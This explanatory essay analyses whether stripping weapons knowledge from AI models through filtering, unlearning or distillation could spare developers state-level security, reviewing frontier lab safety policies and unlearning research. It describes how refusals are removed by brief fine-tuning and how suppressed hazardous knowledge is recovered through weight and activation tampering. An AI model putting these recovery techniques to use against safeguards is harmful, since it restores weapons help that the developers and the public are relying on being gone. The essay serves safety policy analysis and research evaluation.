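# Removing weapons knowledge from AI models to avoid the need for nation-state-level security

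## Why developers would remove weapons knowledge to avoid state-level security

Large AI models learn from huge amounts of text, including a good deal of science relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Several AI companies have published safety policies that apply once a model knows enough to help someone make such a weapon. These policies include protection against theft, because a spy service that copies a model can use it without the company's controls. A well-run company can keep out ordinary criminals, but keeping out a determined state is far harder, and perhaps no company today could keep out the most capable states.

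If a general-purpose model never learned weapons science, or lost it, a state that stole the model would gain little towards building a weapon, and the developer's existing security might be enough. Whether that follows depends partly on how models store knowledge and partly on what companies have promised, and those promises have changed considerably since 2025.

### Weights, uplift and thresholds

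A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which hold everything it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Developers produce the weights in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses most of the computing power. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of books, papers, web pages and code, and it picks up facts and skills in the process. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a much smaller set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests. It costs much less than pretraining.

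Most of the safeguards that stop a commercial model from helping someone build a weapon are separate from its weights. Developers run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. They also vet some customers and watch for suspicious accounts. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without any of these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company, which makes the Claude models, finished an automated system in October 2026 that looks for ways to bypass its own biological-weapons classifiers, a step towards staying ahead of state-sponsored attackers. Such work makes the product safer but does not protect against misuse of a stolen copy. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version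 2.2* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that, for this reason, its safeguards might not pass its own tests once outsiders had the weights.

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with a model than with the means it already has, so what a thief gains from a stolen model depends on who the thief is. A student with a basic science degree may gain a lot from a model that can patiently teach the published literature. A government laboratory already has the literature, specialists, equipment and money, and would gain mainly from a model that supplied what its own people could not. A model therefore becomes dangerous in a novice's hands well before it is worth stealing for a state programme.

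A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Because of the difference just described, developers have tended to set one threshold for help to novices and a higher one for help to experts. Developers define a state-uplift threshold by substantial help to a state weapons programme or a comparable expert team. The novice and state-uplift thresholds call for different defences. Anthropic reasoned in 2025 that the novice threat involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets users past the safeguards) than from theft. A state programme is a single actor with spies who could steal the model.

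### Anthropic's threshold for state programmes

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy made if-then commitments to put a given set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place if a model reached a given level of ability. Anthropic added the state-uplift threshold, its second for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, in version 2.1 on 31 March 2025. Version 2.2, published in May 2025, kept this threshold.

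The lower threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, CBRN-3, covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic proposed to judge this by comparing what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialist training. The higher threshold, CBRN-4, was the ability to "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that have expert teams. Anthropic's examples were novel weapons design, a large acceleration of existing work, and a dramatic lowering of technical barriers. Its working definition of CBRN-4 was narrower and covered only biological weapons. The model would have to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

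That definition concerns a state with middling scientists. A government that already runs a world-class programme would gain little by this measure, and the governments best able to break into a well-defended company generally don't have middling scientists. Theft by a leading power still matters, because stolen weights are easy to copy and a state can pass them on to an ally or lose them to another thief. Developers therefore need to protect a model from more than just the states it would help.

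Each threshold came with a set of safeguards. For CBRN-3, Anthropic required ASL-3, whose security measures were meant to protect against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that target many organisations without singling out Anthropic. They were not meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state actors with comparable means, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model did not meaningfully increase those actors' ability to do harm. The strategy of removing weapons knowledge builds on this reasoning, since a developer does not need to protect a model from a state that would gain nothing by stealing it.

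Anthropic wrote only that it *expected* CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 standards for deployment and security, and that it planned to describe those standards in a later update. It never did. The clearest hint of what they would contain appeared beside a threshold for AI research ability, where Anthropic explained that ASL-4 security would protect against theft of the weights by state-level adversaries. Still, the policy as a whole committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so on the face of it, the company would have had to stop if it crossed CBRN-4 without that level of security. However, a footnote said that if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent measures, Anthropic might lower its own while pressing the US government to act.

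### What protection against a state involves

The usual scale for grading security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It grades a system by the strongest kind of attacker the system would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, some days, up to $1,000 |
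| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, some weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten people, some months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

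In this literature, nation-state-level security means SL4 and SL5. In the post that introduced its 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. That judgement does not cover SL4, the level Anthropic now associates with help to expert weapons teams. SL4 is very demanding, but nobody in these documents calls it impossible. Part of the case for removing weapons knowledge depends on conflating the two levels.

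SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how high a priority the theft is for the attacker. A model that could turn a mediocre weapons programme into a first-rate one might well be a top-priority target for some intelligence service, and SL4 would then fall short. A developer who takes that risk seriously can either wait for security that does not exist yet or make the model less attractive to steal.

Even security short of SL5 takes a lot of staff and time. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security alone to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Late in 2026, the company postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, partly to strengthen the protection of its weights, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security projects and fixed over 18,000 security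 issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Companies under such pressure have an obvious reason to want a method that keeps the general model below the threshold.

### The rewrite of 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and gave three reasons. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place alone. Anthropic considered defining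 ASL-4 so that it would be easy to meet, but rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead it split the policy into a list of things it plans to do whatever others do and a list of things it believes the whole industry should do.

As part of this, Anthropic renamed the state-uplift threshold "novel chemical/biological weapons production" (CB-2) and reworded it. Anthropic changed the wording again in May.

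| Policy version | Who gains | What the model does for them | Scale of harm | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantial uplift, for example through new weapons designs or much faster work | Not specified | ASL-4, expected but never defined |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significant help in making or obtaining weapons and deploying them | Far beyond COVID-19 | At least ASL-3 as company plan; roughly SL4 as industry recommendation |
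| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | A well-resourced team | Replaces the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, end to end | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the word "state" from the definition. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation, as Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the policy institute GovAI. Anyone who wants to keep a model below Anthropic's present threshold therefore has to worry about biology and chemistry, but no longer about nuclear physics.

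Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the current wording of the threshold. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind. This means that a well-resourced team, say one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading programmes, could use the model for everything from design through testing and formulation to dissemination, without recruiting one of the small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, it would otherwise need. The policy judges what the team would otherwise need against a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because that baseline does not move as better open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, come out, a developer cannot stay under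 the threshold simply by observing that free models now offer the same help.

Anthropic described the change to the threshold as a clarification of its intent in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document about the model's testing. It also said that its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold still worked. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the card in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* and notes that this is Anthropic's own judgement, which reviewers or regulators might not share. The two wordings do differ in some cases. A model that doubled the speed of an expert team without replacing any specialist would arguably have met the February wording but not the present one. The present wording is broader in another respect, because it refers to harm comparable to that of COVID-19 rather than far beyond it.

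The larger change is in what Anthropic plans to do once a model crosses the threshold. On its own, the company now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying pathways, and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. ASL-3, as the 2025 policy defined it, does not cover targeted attacks by states. Only in its recommendations for industry does Anthropic propose a stronger measure, which asks each developer for a strong case that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights would significantly raise the odds of an attacker causing such a catastrophe. This would "likely" require security roughly in line with SL4, depending on the capabilities of the strongest plausible attackers, excluding those already bound by a credible governance regime. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally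 and unconditionally.

Version 3.4 contains some conditional promises. If Anthropic had a clear lead, or if all its competitors could show strong safety measures, it would delay development and deployment until its own case was good enough. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by a threshold for automating AI research, so neither would apply to a model that crossed only CB-2. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is comparable. This promise covers weapons risks, but Anthropic adds that it would not necessarily delay anything to keep it. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the policy does not cover.

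The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if keeping the world safe requires everything on the industry list, then anything less from Anthropic must be insufficient. Williams and Freund thought the change weakened future security commitments but not existing ones, and came to believe that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would probably not have kept. They also mention a justification for the rewrite, which is that Anthropic had an incentive under the old rules not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. A developer deciding whether its removal of weapons knowledge had worked would have a similar incentive to conclude that it had.

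No version of Anthropic's policy since February requires the company to reach SL4 because a model can help weapons experts, so it is under less pressure to use this strategy than it was in 2025. It still has reasons to keep its general model below the capability threshold. A stolen model would be just as dangerous without a commitment to prevent the theft. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds in the industry list and, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet the matching standard, so any shortfall would be public. It also hopes that third parties, in the end probably governments, will enforce such standards on every frontier developer, which would make the recommendation binding.

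### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The two other large developers attach different security requirements to their top weapons thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for biological and chemical ability. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or carry out the whole engineering cycle through connected tools without human intervention. OpenAI required security controls of a matching standard for High. It had not yet defined a standard for Critical, and wrote that it would halt further development until it had. It did not specify a RAND security level for either threshold.

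Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had a single misuse threshold for CBRN weapons. It covered help to actors with low to medium resources, and Google DeepMind recommended security of about SL2 for it, two steps below what Anthropic recommends for CB-2. Because the framework had no threshold for state uplift, removing weapons knowledge could not keep a model below one. The strategy therefore offers the most under OpenAI's wording, where crossing the upper threshold means stopping, less under Anthropic's, and on paper almost nothing under Google DeepMind's.

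### The argument for removal

Put as an argument, the strategy needs five premises.

1. What triggers the requirement for state-level security is weapons ability held in the model's weights.
2. The developer can remove that ability.
3. The ability stays removed when a state holds the weights and tries to bring it back.
4. The model stays useful for the work people want from it.
5. Nothing else about the model triggers the same requirement.

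If all five hold, the developer can protect its general model against criminals and opportunists, as it would any other valuable model. If a state stole the weights, the developer would suffer a commercial loss, but the theft would not help the state with weapons. If any of the five fails, removal no longer justifies this lower level of security, although a developer might still want it as one of several layers of defence.

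The first premise has good textual support, and Anthropic's reasons for excluding state attackers from ASL-3 security are essentially the same. But ability "held in the weights" is narrower than what the 2026 threshold covers, which is what a team could accomplish using the model. A team can give a model textbooks and papers or connect it to a search engine, and a model that reasons well may do a lot with material that wasn't in its training data.

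Proving that weapons knowledge is gone is as much a difficulty as removing it. Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether its models had passed a threshold, because a high score on biology questions did not establish what a real team could do in a laboratory. Low scores are more informative. A model that fails questions any competent graduate could answer is unlikely to replace a world-leading specialist, so removal could give a developer back the strong argument for low risk that Anthropic had lost. But some removal methods make a model fail test questions while leaving the knowledge in its weights.

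The strategy's weakest premise is that a thief could not recover the removed knowledge, a problem that Anthropic's 2025 policy already took into account. Its testers had to assume that the weights could be stolen, and to allow for what realistic attackers could add through fine-tuning, better prompting and extra software. They also left a safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it past the threshold. By that rule, a model stripped of weapons knowledge would still count as dangerous if a thief could restore the knowledge with modest resources. However, testers only had to consider techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. A state has both, so passing such a test would not establish what a state could do. Version 3.4 of the policy also mentions harm through "stolen or modified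 model weights", but does not specify what resources to assume for the modification.

Instead of stealing a filtered model and restoring its weapons knowledge, a state could teach the missing science to an open-weight model or pretrain its own. Theft helps its weapons programme only if restoring the knowledge takes fewer resources, or produces a better model, than these alternatives. Theft may still be the better option when restoring the knowledge takes as many resources as teaching it to an open-weight model, because the stolen model may be better at general reasoning and planning.

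The remaining two premises concern the useful knowledge the developer wants to keep and the model's other dangerous capabilities. The science behind biological weapons overlaps with vaccine research, microbiology and much of medicine, so removing more weapons knowledge also removes more of this useful knowledge. Anthropic also recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, and a state could find such a model worth stealing even if the model had no knowledge of pathogens.

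### Three routes

Developers can remove weapons knowledge in three ways. Data filtering takes selected material out of the training data before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Unlearning alters a model after training so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. The third way is to keep the dangerous knowledge in a restricted-access model for vetted users and give everyone else a model without it. Developers may combine these methods, since the public model in the third approach must still be made to lack the knowledge. They can do this by filtering, unlearning, or a training method such as gradient routing, which steers what a model learns from chosen data into parameters that the developer can later delete.

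The main research proposals for these methods focused more on misuse than espionage. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) proposed unlearning to stop users from extracting weapons knowledge from a model, and suggested that approved researchers could still access the original. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) proposed filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024, partly as a way to localise and remove unwanted abilities. The open-weight work applies most directly to theft by states, because anyone who downloads a model has the same access to its weights as a state that steals one. The state would differ in having more money, staff and patience.

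Anthropic's 2025 policy included a distantly related measure. For a model whose safeguards were not ready, the policy listed downgrading to a less capable model "in a particular domain" as one stopgap. This would have changed the product but left the original weights as they were. The trusted access that Anthropic offers now, which exempts vetted users from the classifiers, also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who stole them would have it.

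A true restricted-access model would need its own weights or a removable part. Those weights would remain above the threshold and need full protection against states, but the developer would have fewer copies to guard, on fewer machines, with fewer people able to access them. Such a model would have to be kept somewhere like the highly restricted computing clusters that Anthropic had set up by late 2026 to train and run its most sensitive models.

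## Unlearning after training, and why suppressed knowledge returns

Unlearning is the least expensive way to attempt removal because it takes only a short extra round of training on a finished model. It lowers scores on weapons-related tests, often to the level of guessing, and may help protect against people who use the model only through the company's product. But the evidence since 2024 is mostly discouraging about whether it reduces what a thief can get out of stolen weights.

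### Four reasons a model may give no help

A model may give a user nothing useful about a dangerous pathogen for any of four reasons. It may refuse, although it could answer. A classifier may block the exchange. The knowledge may be suppressed, so that the facts are still in the weights but the model's processing goes wrong when the topic comes up. Or the knowledge may be absent because the model never learned it. These cases look much alike to the user, but they differ greatly in what someone who stole the weights could get from the model.

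| State | Why the user gets no help | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Training taught the model to decline | The knowledge, and a tendency to refuse that brief fine-tuning removes |
| Blocked output | A separate program stops the question or the answer | The knowledge, without the program |
| Suppressed knowledge | The model's processing fails on this topic | The knowledge, behind an obstacle of uncertain strength |
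| Absent knowledge | The model never learned the topic | A model that the thief would have to teach |

Refusals and classifiers do not prevent misuse of stolen weights, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about open-weight models. A model's lack of weapons knowledge is the only safeguard that clearly still works after theft. Suppressing the knowledge might also work if the suppression were hard enough to undo.

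Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the difference between suppressed and absent knowledge an exact form. They consider a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method had really removed this fact, the resulting weights would look the same whichever year was correct, apart from the randomness of training. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning process. Full removal then means

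I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Under suppression, the weights still reveal the year to someone who knows how to look. The definition only covers facts that are practically impossible to guess. Much of what a weapons team would want from a model is skill and reasoning, which the model might reconstruct from things the developer chose to keep.

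### How researchers test removal

Researchers begin an unlearning experiment by collecting two bodies of text. One represents the forget domain, for example papers on enhanced pathogens, and the other represents the retain domain, such as general biology or Wikipedia articles. After unlearning, they expect the model to do badly on questions about the first domain and as well as before on questions about the second.

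The standard test of weapons knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with one of the main unlearning methods. It contains 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). Each question has four answer choices, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. To check that the model is still useful, researchers usually run MMLU, a set of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine.

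WMDP is a proxy benchmark in which more than half of the questions concern hacking and none concern nuclear or radiological weapons. Its multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can plan a series of experiments or work out why one failed, which is closer to what Anthropic's threshold for expert teams describes. Some of the questions are also harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge, including one that asked which command changes a file's permissions. It calculated that a model that had lost only the dangerous material would score about 30% on the cybersecurity questions. A model that scores 25% on them has probably lost some ordinary computing knowledge as well.

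A score at chance does not show that the knowledge is gone, because a model can fail a test for other reasons. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), the researchers altered the internal signals of a seven-billion-parameter model while it was running, without changing its weights. Its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and it lost less than one point on MMLU. Anyone who copied the weights would still have had the original model, with all its knowledge.

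Researchers test for recovery by fine-tuning the unlearned model briefly and measuring how much of the lost score comes back. If the fine-tuning texts contain the answers, however, they may simply teach the model the subject again. One way to avoid this is to fine-tune on unrelated text. Another, devised by Deeb and Roger, is to fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test on others that cannot be inferred from them. A third is to compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget domain. If the unlearned model learns the material faster, it must have retained something from its earlier training.

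### How the methods work

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input, and the last layer predicts the next piece of text. Unlearning methods act on either this prediction or the activations. Nearly all of them train the model to reduce a single number, the loss, which has two parts. One part falls as the model does worse on forget-domain text, and the other rises as the model changes on retain-domain text.

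The simplest method is gradient difference, which trains the model to minimize −L_forget + L_retain. L_forget measures how badly the model predicts text from the domain it should forget, and L_retain measures how badly it predicts text from the domain it should retain. Training therefore makes the model worse on the forget domain while keeping it good on the retain domain. The formula doesn't limit how bad the model can become on the forget domain, and in practice the damage tends to spread to other domains.

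Entropy maximisation has a more moderate target. The loss is L_uniform + L_retain, where L_uniform measures how far the model's prediction is from an even spread over every possible next word. The model learns to have no preference among answers, rather than to give wrong ones. This can still do a lot of harm to the model's other abilities. When *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) applied a version of it to two small models, WMDP accuracy fell close to random guessing, but MMLU accuracy also dropped substantially.

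Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method published with WMDP, acts on the activations.

1. The researchers choose a random direction in the space of activations at one layer and keep it fixed.
2. They feed the model forget-domain text and adjust the weights of a few layers so that the activations move towards that direction, whatever the text says.
3. At the same time they feed it retain-domain text and penalise any drift away from the activations of the original model.

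The loss is ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖², where h gives the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original. x_f and x_r are forget and retain text, u is the random direction, c sets how far to push the forget-text activations along u, and α sets the weight on preserving the retain-text activations. When the forbidden topic appears, the later layers receive noise instead of meaningful activations, and the model tends to produce gibberish.

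Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, is a similar method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. It also changes the model's activations on harmful text. Training makes them perpendicular to the original model's activations, rather than moving them toward a fixed random target, so that the later layers can no longer use them to continue the harmful answer.

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), was an attempt to make unlearning last. Its first stage, like RMU, pushes the activations for forget-domain text towards random vectors. The second stage uses meta-learning, which repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives it. Its developers tested TAR against 28 attacks of up to 5,000 training steps (a step is one update of the weights) and called it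 the first method to prove robust under such rigorous tests.

All of these losses reward a change in the model's behaviour, and none measures whether the facts are still stored. Pretraining builds up knowledge from trillions of words and word fragments, whereas a typical unlearning run uses one or two thousand short passages. The easiest way for training to reduce the loss may be to make the model recognise the topic and disrupt whatever follows. The standard data may encourage this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had trouble getting most methods to work with the texts supplied with WMDP, especially in biology. They suspected that the forget and retain texts differed in so many incidental ways that a method could tell them apart without learning anything about the subject.

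### The tests of 2024 and 2025

Three groups reached much the same conclusion about unlearning within a few months of 2024. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with two versions made for the study, one using another unlearning method, NPO, and the other using ordinary refusal training on the same topics. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions. Fine-tuning on ten examples of harmless retain-domain text raised the RMU version's score from 29.9% to 61.6%, the NPO version's from 29.5% to 52.7%, and the refusal-trained version's from 27.9% to 57.0%. General ability fell by less than two points. On this test, fine-tuning reversed RMU, then perhaps the strongest unlearning method for hazardous knowledge, more completely than it reversed refusal training.

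Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model to 64.7% by interfering with its activations as it ran. They did not change its weights, so the weights must have held the knowledge all along. A restored score may overstate what a model can do, however. Placing a specially optimised string of text before each question brought the RMU model back to 53.9%, but its answers in conversation were often wrong and overconfident. It was better at picking the right option than at explaining the subject, and a weapons team would need the explanation.

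Deeb and Roger applied their split test to Llama 3 8B. They used four sets of facts, including a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed and a set of historical events with their years. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. They measured recovery by dividing its accuracy by that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. At least 88% of the accuracy returned after unlearning with RMU, gradient difference or a method that trains on wrong answers, wherever the model had learned the facts in pretraining and stayed useful after unlearning. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one test with RMU, they let general accuracy fall as low as 25%, and most of the forgotten facts still came back.

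Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on random birthdays for made-up people and then unlearned them. Gradient difference and the wrong-answer method did much better on these facts, with less than 35% of the accuracy returning. Knowledge that a model acquired late seems easier to remove, so researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts may overestimate how well it works on weapons science, which commercial models learn mostly in pretraining. Deeb and Roger caution that if a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, their test might recover nothing although all the facts were still there, so a failed recovery is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a successful one is that it remains.

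*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning unlearned models on ordinary web text with no special connection to biology returned their biology scores to about the original level, in most cases within 100 steps.

By 2025 there were more unlearning methods, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight of them in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They made 64 unlearned versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, added the published TAR model, and tested all 65 against the same eleven attacks. Five attacks used only the text of the prompt. The other six altered the model's weights or activations, which someone who stole the model could do but an ordinary customer could not. For each method, the table gives the version with the best balance between forgetting and usefulness.

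| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU | Open-ended answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

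Unlearning held up fairly well against prompts in this experiment. Circuit breaking lost only two points, and the model remained nearly as fluent as the original. But every method that left the model usable failed against tampering. The fine-tuning attacks used no more than 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. A company could reasonably use circuit breaking as one layer of defence against misuse by its customers, but it does almost nothing to justify lowering security against theft.

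TAR was the exception, as the best attack raised its score only to 36%. But Che and colleagues thought this resistance unremarkable because the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. Their attacks were also very short. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test, using the model and code that TAR's developers had released. They repeated three of the developers' attacks, each of 1,000 steps. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. The best run of every attack passed 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

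Qi and colleagues found other problems in how the developers had measured success. An earlier version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version no longer had this flaw, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology. Of the 28 attacks in the original evaluation, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Fine-tuning on the retain text alone, which contains none of the forgotten material, restored most of the score. Qi and colleagues suspected that TAR worked mainly by making further training unstable at the start.

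One proposal is for developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard resists, as safe makers do. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A state that had stolen a model would have specialists, its own computers and as many months as it wanted, and none of these tests gives attackers comparable resources.

Nearly all of the experiments used models with about seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, which might resist recovery better or worse. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the small filtered models of *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, and its writer knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of recovery grows with model size. Still, the knowledge in these experiments returned after tens or hundreds of steps, and with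 some methods after one. Recovery would have to become enormously harder with size to be a serious obstacle for a government.

### Newer unlearning results

Work from 2026 has improved on these methods but has not changed the basic finding. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned several well-known unlearned models on part of the biology benchmark, holding back the test questions. Some of the models' developers had claimed robustness. None of the unlearning methods prevented the knowledge from returning once the training settings had been searched thoroughly. Because the fine-tuning used material from the forget domain, it may have taught the models new information as well as recovering what they already had. For a developer worried about theft, that distinction matters less than the result, because a state that stole the model could fine-tune it in the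 same way.

Some newer defences slow recovery. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a form of immunisation to NPO, meant to make later fine-tuning less effective, and tests it on Zephyr-7B. After fine-tuning on 60 examples from the forget domain, the immunised model answered 36% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 63% for the model with NPO alone, which is about what Łucki and colleagues measured for Zephyr-7B before any unlearning. But 60 examples is a very small attack, and TAR also looked durable until other researchers repeated its developers' own attacks a few more times.

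Other work makes unlearning less damaging to a model's general abilities. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduces a method that lowered biology and cybersecurity scores more than RMU did on models of 8 and 34 billion parameters. General accuracy was slightly better than with RMU, though still below that of the original models. Lower scores are progress against misuse by ordinary users, but they do not directly address theft, because RMU's weakness there is that the suppressed knowledge can be recovered.

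Defences are still hard to compare because researchers have proposed dozens of them and each group has tended to choose its own attacks for testing. This is partly why TAR looked stronger than it was. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a shared set of attacks and defences, and measures both harmful behaviour and general ability after tampering. Shared tests should make exaggerated claims rarer, but a fixed list of attacks cannot include the new ones an opponent will invent.

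### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues offer the best answer to this problem. They accept that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights, so they propose discarding those weights and training a new model by distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already do this to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. If the teacher has undergone unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student should learn the teacher's behavior but not the knowledge that unlearning only suppressed.

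Their first experiment shows that a model's starting weights affect how quickly it relearns removed knowledge. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone, with Korean standing in for the dangerous knowledge. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly, as if it had never seen Korean. They trained a third model, the student, to match the oracle in the same way, but started it from random weights. Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps under ten different settings and recorded the best result an attacker could have got. The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the student relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened when the knowledge to remove was multiplication and division and the knowledge to keep was addition and subtraction.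 Even unlearning that looked perfect from a model's outputs would therefore not protect a stolen model that kept its old weights.

A real developer has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers that had been unlearned with gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU. The students again resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained only on filtered data.

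Distilling into a completely fresh model costs about as much as training one. To reduce this, they developed a version that damages the old weights only partly before distillation. The student's starting weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where θ_suppressed stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α at 0 the student starts as the unlearned model. With α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. More damage gave more durable removal and required more computing to repair. At the strongest setting the result matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing power. The developer also had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data as belonging to the forget domain, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. For a frontier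 developer, 60–80% of a pretraining run is an enormous cost. It would be much easier to accept if the company had planned to distil the model anyway.

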